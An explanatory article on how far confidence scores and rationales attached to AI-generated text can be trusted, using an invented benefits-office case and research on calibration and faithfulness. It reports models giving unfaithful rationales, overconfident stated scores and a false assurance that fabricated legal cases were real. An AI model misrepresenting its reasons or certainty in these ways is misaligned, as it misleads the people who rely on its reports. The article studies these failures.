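# Confidence Scores and Rationales in AI-Written Text: What They Tell an Outside Reader

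## What does it mean to explain a generated text, and to whom?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Companies and public bodies use language models to summarise files for their own staff and to draft letters, reports, notices and web pages for people outside. The output often carries some signal about itself. One such signal is a confidence score, a number presented as the probability that the output, or part of it, is correct. Another is a rationale, a reason the model gives in ordinary language for its output. Other signals include hedges (wording such as "probably" or "I am not sure"), links to sources, and AI labels (notices that AI generated or altered the text).

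How much a reader can do with confidence scores and rationales depends on whether the reader is internal or external. An internal reader works inside the organisation, reads AI output as part of the job and can usually check it against the sources. An external reader receives the finished text and usually cannot see the prompt (the instructions and material given to the model), the source files or the record of the model's intermediate output.

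### One token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step t, the model computes P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of each token in its vocabulary given all the tokens so far. The software then picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the computation again. After "The applicant's savings are", a model might give "above" a probability of 60% and "below" 25%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. If the software picks "above", that word becomes part of the input for every later token. A later sentence may contradict it, but the software does not go back and change it.

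When a user asks a model why it wrote something, the question is added to the text and the model goes on predicting tokens. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the model therefore generates the explanation the same way it generated the original output, without inspecting its training data, its parameters or the internal activity that led to that output. Sarkar calls such text an "exoplanation" because it stands outside the thing it explains. Asking for the answer and the reason in a single prompt changes little. The request for a reason may influence the answer, but the reason still comes from next-token prediction. Models that write out their working before they answer differ in that the working can shape the answer, because it is already in the text when the answer is generated.

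A model produces stated confidence, a figure it writes out on request, in the same way. The "92" in "confidence 92%" is a likely continuation of the text before it, and the model can produce it without counting anything. Only measurement can show whether such figures match the share of outputs that are right, which researchers call calibration.

Sarkar retells a well-known case in which people missed this. New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and that they could be found in legal databases. The lawyer treated this reply as verification, but it was the same kind of output as the made-up cases.

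Sarkar's argument assumes that the model, while writing E, has no access to information about how it produced O. There is some evidence that this assumption is partly false. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had several models guess how another model would answer slightly altered cases, first without and then with that model's explanation of its original answer. Across 18 models, the explanations reduced wrong guesses by a net 11% to 37%, and they helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. But 5–15% of the explanations led every guessing model to the wrong answer. So a rationale can carry information about the model, but an outside reader cannot tell from the wording whether a particular one does.

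### The benefits office

Suppose a woman applies to a benefits office for help with her rent. The office pays only people with savings below £16,000. Her forty-page file contains the form, payslips, bank statements, a tenancy agreement and some letters. A caseworker has a language model summarise it, and part of the summary reads: "Savings above the limit. Confidence 92%. Reason: the March bank statement shows £17,200." The summary omits a letter on page 31, in which the applicant's sister says that £3,000 of that money is hers. The caseworker, who has a long queue, refuses the claim and has the model draft a letter: "We cannot pay you because your savings are above £16,000." The applicant is sent this letter, but not the confidence score or the reference to the March statement.

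British public bodies already work in roughly this way. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group in October 2026, reports that the Home Office, the interior ministry, uses two generative AI tools in every asylum decision. One summarises the claimant's case. Claimants do not learn that AI summarised it, and Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, adds that claimants may correct the record of their interview but may not see the summary, which is what the decision maker reads. Of 203 summaries the ministry checked, 45 failed. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, reports from a government transparency record that the Disclosure and Barring Service,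 which decides who may not work with children, now attaches an AI summary to each referral its caseworkers read, about 1,200 cases a month. The service has published no accuracy figure.

In the invented office, the caseworker can see the following and the applicant cannot:

- the summary, and, for anyone who compares it with the file, what it leaves out
- the figure of 92%
- the model's reason, with its pointer to the March statement
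- the file as the office holds it, including internal notes and anything other agencies sent
- the prompt, if the office lets its caseworkers open it
- the model's first draft of the letter, and what the caseworker changed
- whatever the office knows about how often such summaries turn out wrong

She may not know that a model was involved. But she knows better than anyone in the office whose money it is, and if she saw the summary she could find the mistake in a minute. The letter contains a conclusion she can dispute but doesn't show where it came from.

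### Four questions a reader may have

Someone who reads the summary or the letter may want to know whether it is true, what it is based on, why it says what it does, or who is responsible for it. People tend to treat these as one question under the word "explain", but each of the signals that come with AI text helps mainly with one of them.

| Signal | Question it bears on | In the benefits office | What stays open |
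|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Is it true? | "Confidence 92%" | Whether the figure covers the £17,200, the finding that she is over the limit, or the whole summary |
| Rationale | Why does it say this? | "The March bank statement shows £17,200" | Whether the statement had any influence on the sentence |
| Source link | What is it based on? | A link to the March statement | What the other pages contain, including page 31 |
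| AI label | Who answers for it? (in part) | "We used AI to draft this letter" | Which person or team stands behind the decision |

The AI label answers its question least well, because it identifies a tool, which cannot revisit a claim. A source link is often more useful than its row in the table suggests, because a reader with access to the source can also check whether the statement is true.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, makes similar distinctions for organisations that must explain AI-assisted decisions. Its *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types of explanation. Four match the questions above: safety and performance (how accurate and reliable the system is), data (what information went into this decision), rationale (the reasons for the outcome) and responsibility (who runs the system and whom to contact for a human review).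 The other two concern fairness and the system's impact. The ICO also separates explanations of one outcome from explanations of the process behind the system, and asks organisations to consider whether they are addressing staff, the people affected or auditors. A figure like 92% looks like information about one outcome, but the evidence that would make it believable concerns the process: a record of many earlier summaries and how many were right.

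The question "Why does it say this?" is ambiguous. A reader may want to know the cause, meaning what in the prompt, the training data or the network led to these words, or may want a justification. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) takes the second reading and holds that people want reasons that, if true, would make sense of the answer. The refusal letter adds a third reading, because the applicant is asking why the office refused her, and a caseworker made that decision.

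### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers call these two readings faithfulness and plausibility, and an explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to humans.

The summary gives the £17,200 in the March statement as its reason. Suppose an engineer removes that statement from the file, runs the model again, and still gets "savings above the limit". The engineer then puts the statement back and removes a stamp on page 1 that reads "previously refused", and the summary changes to "savings below the limit". The stamp had determined the conclusion, so the reason the caseworker saw was unfaithful, even though it was plausible and its figure was accurate. If the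 model had instead written "the file bears a stamp from an earlier refusal", the rationale would have been faithful. No caseworker would have accepted it as a ground for anything, but it would have helped him far more, because it would have prompted him to check the file again.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, give a medical example. A model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, but the prediction is actually based on the number of days since the last appointment. The physician finds the stated reason sensible and looks no further. In their opposite example, a pupil asks for the value of 5!, which the model may simply have memorised. A faithful explanation would then teach the pupil nothing, while 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 would show how to work out the answer. They conclude that whether faithfulness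 or plausibility matters depends on the use, and that medicine, law and finance require faithfulness.

Neither plausibility nor faithfulness is the same as truth. An explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong conclusion. A reader also cannot detect faithfulness by reading carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since every explanation simplifies and so loses something. One can instead ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task, and answering that requires tests on the model itself.

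### Is a useful reason good enough?

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds a third property to these two: utility, or whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. Researchers disagree about how far utility can make up for doubtful faithfulness.

Despite that title, Sarkar largely favours usefulness. People explain themselves to one another without mentioning neurons. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, and an account of the network's arithmetic would only distract them. Sarkar would have the system state that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer to prompt the reader to think. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, likewise want decision makers to treat a model's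 rationales as arguments to weigh. A doctor, for example, would get the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and make the diagnosis alone. They caution, however, that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so usefulness complements faithfulness but does not replace it.

Even if a rationale is just an argument, its origin probably matters until the reader can check the argument against something else. A thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. They imagine a program that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions as a result, even though every highlight is false as an account of how the program works.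 In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that plausibility is a matter of the explainer's incentives, and that pursuing it in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, takes the strictest position, though it concerns models that explain people's decisions rather than the models' own outputs. Wang distinguishes predicting a decision from producing a plausible rationale for it, and both from explaining it. A system that predicts well and gives a fluent reason earns credit for the first two, but not for explanation until some evidence links its rationale to whatever produced the decision. Defenders of models reply that people cannot observe their own brain processes either, a parallel that *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* also draws. Wang answers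 that psychologists do not take human reports at face value. Experimenters have secretly switched the outcomes of people's choices, and people still gave convincing reasons for the switched outcomes.

The refusal letter is such a case, because the caseworker made the decision and the model wrote the reasons afterwards. Wang suggests swapping the outcome as one check. If the model is told that the claim succeeded and drafts an equally persuasive approval from the same file, the persuasiveness of the refusal is no evidence of why the caseworker refused. Wang allows that a rationale that helps someone understand, contest or act on a decision may count as an explanation for that purpose. This narrows the disagreement considerably but leaves open which readers get such help.

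The caseworker can use even an unfaithful reason, because it directs him to the March statement and he has the rest of the file. The applicant has only the reason in the letter to act on, and even a true one may not help her. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives an example from the American rules on public housing. A family has assets above $100,000 and owns a home it could live in, and either fact alone disqualifies it. A model with the rules and the application in its prompt explained the refusal by the assets alone. The reason was true and cited the right regulation, but a family that reduced its assets and applied again would be refused because of the home.

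Arunkumar tested 20 models on refusals under seven sets of rules, including housing, food assistance and student aid. Where several grounds applied, 37% of the explanations that fully stated one true ground still left the person unable to reverse the refusal by changing the facts cited. The cases were synthetic, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in real offices. But the same problem can arise whenever a refusal has two independent grounds. If the benefits office also lacked proof of the woman's residence, she could clear up the matter of her sister's £3,000, be refused again, and only then learn about the missing document.

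## Where does a confidence score come from, and what is it a probability of?

The caseworker's screen shows "Confidence 92%" but not how the software arrived at the figure. At least four procedures could have produced it, and they measure different things. We can compare them on one short answer. The software gives the model the applicant's file and asks whether her savings are above or below the £16,000 limit, and the model answers "above the limit". This is wrong because £3,000 of the £17,200 belongs to her sister, which leaves her £14,200. The scores below are invented to show the arithmetic.

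### Token probabilities

The score that takes the least extra computation uses the probabilities the model has already assigned to the tokens in its answer. If it gave "above" a probability of 0.60, "the" 0.90 and "limit" 0.95, the probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.51. Every extra token shrinks the product, so a long answer tends to score lower than a short one even when both are equally sound. Many researchers therefore take the geometric mean, which for an answer of N tokens is the Nth root of the product. Here that is the cube root of 0.51, or 0.80, so the score for the same three tokens depends on which convention is used. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also correct for length, but admit that the correction has little theoretical justification.

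Both figures measure how likely the model was to produce that wording, not how likely the savings are to be above the limit. A model might divide its probability among "above the limit", "over £16,000" and "too high to qualify", and each phrase would then score low even though all three mean the same thing. The geometric mean also gives "the" as much weight as "above", the only word that matters to the applicant.

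Token probabilities are also getting harder to obtain. Google added them to its Gemini models on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). According to a reply to J_Kvt in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the 3.X models no longer return them, and this is intended. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says token probabilities are available only when the model's reasoning is switched off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its page on using Claude through OpenAI's software kit, lists the setting for requesting them as ignored. An office that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can still read the probabilities, but one that rents these commercial models generally can't.

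### The probability of "true"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models grade their own answers. After the model answers a question, the software puts the question and answer into a new prompt, asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and reads the probability of "(A)" as the next token. They call this P(True). It largely removes the problem of wording, because the judgement rests on one token. If the proposed answer is "above the limit" and the model gives "(A)" 0.55 and "(B)" 0.40, with the rest on other tokens, P(True) is 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.40), or 58%.

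When the prompt contained no solved examples, P(True) was badly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Including 20 graded examples improved it, and for short answers, showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. These were models from 2022, and newer ones may need less help. A more basic weakness is that the same model writes and grades the answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that models had more trouble judging their own answers than answers from smaller models, and if the model missed page 31 when it answered, it may well miss it again when it grades. The method needs token probabilities, a second request and, for good results, a stock of questions with known answers.

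### Agreement in meaning

A third approach is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another run of the same prompt might give a different answer. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly named KRAS G12D.

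Their method has three steps. The software draws several answers, ten in the main experiments, with the usual randomness switched on. It then groups them by meaning: two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model judges. Finally it computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out they are:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of meaning c. The standard version adds up the token probabilities of the answers in each group. A simpler version takes p(c) as the share of answers in the group, needs only the text, and performed about as well.

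Suppose that of ten answers about the savings, seven mean "above the limit", two mean "below" and one means "unclear, because ownership of some money is disputed". The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. If no two answers were worded identically, software that compared exact wording would report 2.30, even though seven answers agree. Entropy describes the question rather than any one answer, and it is not a percentage. To score the answer "above the limit" itself, one can use the share of answers with that meaning, 70%.

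Farquhar and colleagues compared how well different methods of scoring confidence rank answers. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, P(True) 0.698 and entropy over exact wordings 0.691.

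The software can group answers incorrectly. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The software put these in different groups and reported uncertainty where there was hardly any. A more serious weakness is that the method misses errors the model makes consistently. If the model overlooks the sister's letter every time, all ten answers will be "above the limit", the entropy will be 0 and the agreement 100%. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help with systematic mistakes. It also requires generating ten answers instead of one and comparing them.

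### A number on request

The software can also ask the model how confident it is. This requires only a prompt, so it is the one method available to anyone with a chat window. The model in the benefits office produced its "92%" this way.

Models use few distinct numbers when they state their confidence. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, stated only eight different values across a whole dataset, and more than half of them were exactly 95%. Such scores can't rank the cases, because most of them are tied. Merdjanovska and colleagues got finer scores by weighting the digits by their token probabilities. If a model gives "95" a probability of 0.6 and "75" a probability of 0.4, the weighted score is 87. This method again requires access to the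 token probabilities.

A small model can do even worse. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model gave its top level of confidence 97.7% of the time but got only 57.2% of the answers right. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.554), while a score from the token probabilities at the start of the same answers reached 0.701.

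Here are the four methods side by side for "above the limit":

| Method | Score | What the figure is | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 51% or 80% | How likely the model was to write these words, as a product or a geometric mean | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | 58% | How likely the model is to write "True" about the answer | Token probabilities, a second request, ideally graded examples |
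| Agreement in meaning | 70% | How often the model gives an answer with this meaning | Text only, but many requests |
| Stated confidence | 92% | The number the model writes when asked | Text only |

The answer is wrong, even though every score is above 50%. That doesn't refute any of the scores, because answers correctly scored at 58% should be wrong 42% of the time. Only a large number of scored answers could show which method is worth using.

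### Same answer, different score

Even a large number of answers may not settle this question. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compares token probabilities with stated confidence in 20 settings: five open models, each tested on four sets of short questions. It holds fixed each answer, its stated confidence and whether it was marked right or wrong, and changes only the text before the answer when measuring its token probabilities.

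The model received either the bare question followed by "Answer:" or the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. For the same answers, the average token score (the geometric mean) was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. The scores were below the models' accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings with the bare question, and above it in all 20 with the original prompt.

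Part of this is expected, because the models had picked the likeliest token at each step under the original prompt, so the answer was bound to look likely there. But rescaling the scores would not fix the whole problem, because the order of the answers changed too. The AUROC of the token score rose from 0.568 with the bare question to 0.757 with the original prompt, while that of stated confidence, which was left unchanged, stayed at 0.702. On average, a researcher who used the bare question would conclude that stated confidence ranks answers better, while one who used the original prompt would conclude that the token score does.

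The calibration results were just as unstable. Kim and Kang measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten confidence bands. When the prompt was the bare question, the two methods' errors differed by 0.304 on average, and changing the prompt shifted that difference by 0.287. Counting only changes too large to attribute to chance, the method with the better calibration error changed in 8 of the 20 settings, and the method with the better AUROC also changed in 8. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply made little difference.

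Kim and Kang tested stated confidence by giving the models answers and asking only for the probability that each was correct. The models rated a correct answer 0.114 higher when it was in the dataset's standard form than when it was in another accepted form. They rated the standard correct answer only 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong one, and gave the two equal scores in 46% of the pairs. Their stated confidence seems to have depended about as much on phrasing as on truth, at least on these questions.

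The study covers short factual answers from fairly small open models that did not reason before answering. Its exact figures may not apply to a commercial model reading a benefits file, but its practical warning probably does. Suppose the office's supplier tested the software with one prompt and set it to flag every token score below 85%. If a manager later rewrites the prompt, different summaries will pass the same 85% threshold, with no sign of the change on the caseworker's screen. Kim and Kang advise setting any threshold using the prompt that will be in use.

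### Better information inside the model

Sarkar argues that a model writes about itself without inspecting itself. If so, the score it states may have little to do with whatever it has computed about its chances of being right. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for a connection between the two in three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

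Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Miao and Ungar had language models attempt each question 50 times. They then took the activations from before the model began its answer and looked for a weighted sum of them that would predict the share of attempts it got right. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. In one model, the prediction correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence. Miao and Ungar found a second direction in the same way, to predict the number the model writes when asked how confident it is.

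The two directions were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. So the model contains fairly good information about whether it will succeed, but the number it states mostly fails to reflect it. Computing the directions instead from the difference between high and low cases gave a cosine of up to 0.26, so the separation is not quite total. With that second method, the cosine fell as low as −0.63 when a single prompt included instructions both to rate confidence and to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". But the rating comes before the solution in their joint prompt, so the cause may be the double instruction rather than any written reasoning.

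Miao and Ungar also changed the stated number directly. Adding a multiple of the confidence direction to one model's activations while it wrote its score moved its average score on the same mathematics problems from 65% down to 23%, or up to 99%. They then chose the adjustment separately for each question, so that the stated score would match the accuracy predicted from the activations. They report that this improved calibration by a factor of 4 to 7, though their figures for the three models on mathematics problems vary a little more. The calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points, from 35.1 to 3.3, and from 36.0 to 10.7, or by factors of about 4, 11 and 3.

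This is good evidence that a model can have the information and still state its confidence poorly. The method is less promising as a product for the benefits office, because it requires access to the model's activations and a set of questions with known answers, and each final score in the experiment was an average over 50 generations. Anyone with that access already has the prediction from the activations and could display it without making the model write it. Cacioli instead trained the small Gemma model to state a number based on how many of ten attempts it got right. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose to 0.774, but the model wrote almost nothing except 5% and 95%, and its accuracy on the trivia questions dropped by 7.5 points.

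### Which event?

A probability is always the probability of some event, and a bare "92%" doesn't name one. For "above the limit" there are several candidates:

- **The answer is correct.** It isn't, since the applicant's own savings are £14,200.
- **The answer matches the source.** It matches the March statement, which shows £17,200. It doesn't match the whole file, which includes the letter on page 31.
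- **The model would repeat the answer.** It would, about seven times in ten.

P(True) estimates the probability that an answer is correct, agreement among samples measures how often the model repeats an answer, and stated confidence refers to whatever the prompt asked for, if it refers to anything. Scoring whether an answer matches its source requires a prompt or a checking program that compares the answer with particular pages, and a reader would have to know which pages were used.

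A confidence score can also be the probability that a model will answer a question correctly if it tries, which is easy to confuse with the probability that a particular answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict the first probability, which they call P(IK), short for "I know". In an example they credit to Owain Evans, a model is asked to name a composite number (one with divisors other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about 75% of the time, so its P(IK) is about 0.75. But once it has answered "60", the probability that the answer is correct should be close to 1. Miao and Ungar's scores are of the P(IK) kind, since they asked the models how likely they were to solve a problem and compared the reply with 50 attempts. From a well-calibrated score of this kind, the caseworker can learn how well the model does on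 questions like this one, but less about whether the answer in front of him is correct.

"Correct" also needs a definition. In Kim and Kang's main test, an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it. When they required an exact match, accuracy on the same answers fell by an average of 0.106 across three of the four datasets. For a benefits summary, someone would have to decide whether "savings above the limit" is correct when the balance is right but the owner is wrong. A real summary makes dozens of such claims, so there is also the problem of what one score for the whole text could mean.

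### Which cases?

Suppose the supplier defines a score of 92% as the probability that the finding on savings is correct. That figure comes from a record of past cases, in which about 92% of the summaries with this score had the finding right. Whether the caseworker can learn anything about this file from that record depends on how closely the past cases resemble it.

A confidence score trained on one kind of task can be unreliable on another. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict its own success on trivia questions, a score they call P(IK), and the predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On a test that asks for the missing last word of a passage, the same model gave uniformly low scores and ranked its answers with an AUROC of only 0.606. Training on that kind of task as well raised the AUROC to 0.853. On mathematics word problems, which were in neither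 training set, the trivia-trained predictions were mostly too low, and adding three other kinds of task to the training made them too high.

The same thing can happen within a single office. Suppose it checks 1,000 past summaries marked 92% and finds that 920 had the savings right, so the score is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. In 50 of the 1,000 files, some of the money in the account belonged to somebody else, and the model got only 20 of these right, or 40%. It got 900 of the other 950 right, or about 95%. The 40% rate is the relevant one for the woman whose sister's £3,000 is in her account.

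Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem, and more data only partly solves it. The office could keep a separate record for files with disputed ownership, then for disputes between relatives, then for disputes between relatives documented by a letter. Each group is closer to the applicant's case but has fewer files, and soon there are only three or four, too few to support a percentage, so somebody has to choose where to stop. The caseworker could at least ask the supplier which files the 92% was based on, and if he reads page 31 he can see that this file is unusual.

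## Do stated confidence scores match how often models are right?

Suppose the caseworker does ask, and the supplier sends him a record of 100 statements from past summaries, each with the model's stated confidence and a human checker's verdict. The model gave 50 statements a confidence of 90%, and 40 of those were right. It gave the other 50 a confidence of 60%, and 30 of those were right. Researchers usually summarize a record like this with one or more of three measures, and the same scores can look good on one measure and poor on another.

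### Three ways to grade a set of scores

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bands, with fuller bands counting for more:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Band k contains nₖ of the N statements, aₖ is the share of those nₖ statements that are right, and cₖ is their average confidence. An ECE of zero means that average confidence matches accuracy in every band. In the supplier's record, the two differ by 10 points in the 90% band and are equal in the 60% band. Each band holds half the statements, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

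The ECE depends on where the analyst draws the bands. If 35 of the statements marked 60% had been right instead of 30, the model would be 10 points underconfident in that band and 10 points overconfident in the other, and the ECE would be 0.10. An analyst who put all 100 statements into one band would find an average confidence of 75%, an accuracy of 75% and an ECE of 0.

The Brier score needs no bands. It is the average squared gap between each score qᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right statement and 0 for a wrong one:

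Brier = Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)² / N

A statement marked 90% gets a penalty of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. At 60%, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36. The Brier score is the average penalty, so lower is better. Here the total is 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 = 20.5 over 100 statements, which gives a Brier score of 0.205.

The AUROC, or AUC, measures how well the scores help a reader find the mistakes, which neither of the previous two numbers measures directly. If each right statement is paired with each wrong one, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the right statement has the higher score, with ties counted as half. The record has 70 right statements and 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. The right statement has the higher score in 40 × 20 = 800 of them, and the two scores tie in 40 × 10 + 30 × 20 = 1,000. The AUC is (800 + 500) / 2,100, or about 0.62.

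The supplier could lower the ECE to 0 by marking all 100 statements 70%, since 70 of them are right. But every pair would then be a tie, so the AUC would drop to 0.5. With the original scores, a caseworker with time to check 50 statements could pick the ones marked 60% and find 20 of the 30 mistakes. With 70% on everything, he would have to pick at random and would find about 15.

| Marks on the two groups | ECE | Brier | AUC |
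|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% (the original) | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 70% on everything | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 80% and 60% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |

The last row shows the honest repair. The supplier finds from the record that statements marked "90%" were right 80% of the time, and relabels them "80%". Anyone with a good enough record can fix calibration this way. Relabelling cannot fix a low AUC, because it leaves the statements in the same order. The Brier score reflects both faults, but it barely changes when the supplier removes all the information about which statements to check, so it is a poor guide on its own.

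### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (2026), by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, tests whether stated confidence matches accuracy in fifteen commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for a confidence score with every answer, as a whole number from 0 to 100. They keep the questions private so that models cannot learn them in training. A quarter of the questions are spatial puzzles, a quarter are calculations in which one slip makes the answer wrong, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest cannot be answered without direct access to the facts, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

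Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. Picking one of the four options at random and stating 25% confidence each time would give an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that: Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367, much worse than the other four.

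Random guessing is an odd baseline for Brier scores, because a guesser scores well by being usually wrong and reporting low confidence. A model that got 60% of the questions right and gave 60% confidence every time would be perfectly calibrated and much more useful, yet it would get a worse score, 0.24. A fairer baseline is p(1 − p), the Brier score a model would get by giving its overall accuracy p as its confidence on every question. For Claude Opus 4.1, which got 67% right, that is 0.220, and its actual score of 0.191 is better. Gemini 2.5 Flash also beats its baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro about matches its own, and Claude Sonnet 4 does slightly worse. Only Flash-Lite does much worse, scoring 0.367 against a baseline of 0.247. Nearly all its confidence scores were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little to do with whether it was right.

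More accurate models were not always better calibrated. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting both got about 75% of the questions right, but their ECEs were 0.141 and 0.078, respectively. Newer models were not always better calibrated either, since Flash-Lite was one of the most recent Google models in the test. Size was a better predictor, as the larger model in each generation had the lower Brier score.

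The benchmark is limited to English multiple-choice questions with four options, one of them correct, and outsiders cannot inspect the questions. A model summarizing a benefits file does not get four candidate summaries to choose from. The human comparison comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got 70.5% right and scored 0.105. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that two models beat this score, but the margin was 0.002, less than either model's own variation from run to run. All 15 models now have successors.

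### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) registered their analysis plan before testing 11 models, all since superseded, on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%.

That nine-point gap hides large differences in both directions. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 86% and got 36% right. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, OpenAI's o3 stated 76% and got 98% right. Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise. Because confidence is only a rough signal of accuracy, it changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder or easier.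 The overall gap therefore depends partly on the choice of questions, and an easier set of tests could have made the same models look underconfident.

For a reader, overconfidence on hard questions is the worse half of the effect. The benefits office most needs a warning on files with a disputed bank balance or a missing document, but a model with this fault won't lower its score enough on those files.

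One of the six sets is fairly close to what a caseworker would want from a second opinion. The models received a short passage, a question about it and an answer, and were told to treat the answer as their own and state the probability that it was correct. About half of the answers were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% confidence and Claude Haiku 3 averaged 89%, although only 52% of the answers were right and the models could check them against the passage. The o3 model averaged 54%. The models all read the same material, so a finding about one model's scores may be of very little use in judging another's.

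Comparing question sets is a crude way to study difficulty, because a logic puzzle differs from a reading question in many ways at once. Michael and colleagues therefore built a test called LifeEval, in which only the difficulty varies. The model learns a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A guess within 20 years for a man who has reached 80 is nearly safe, while a guess within one year for a 25-year-old is a long shot. The correct probability comes from American government life tables. For a guess of k years and a margin of r, it is

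P = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

where Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i, given the age already reached, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The test can thus compare each stated probability with a real one, which a trivia question, being simply right or wrong, doesn't allow.

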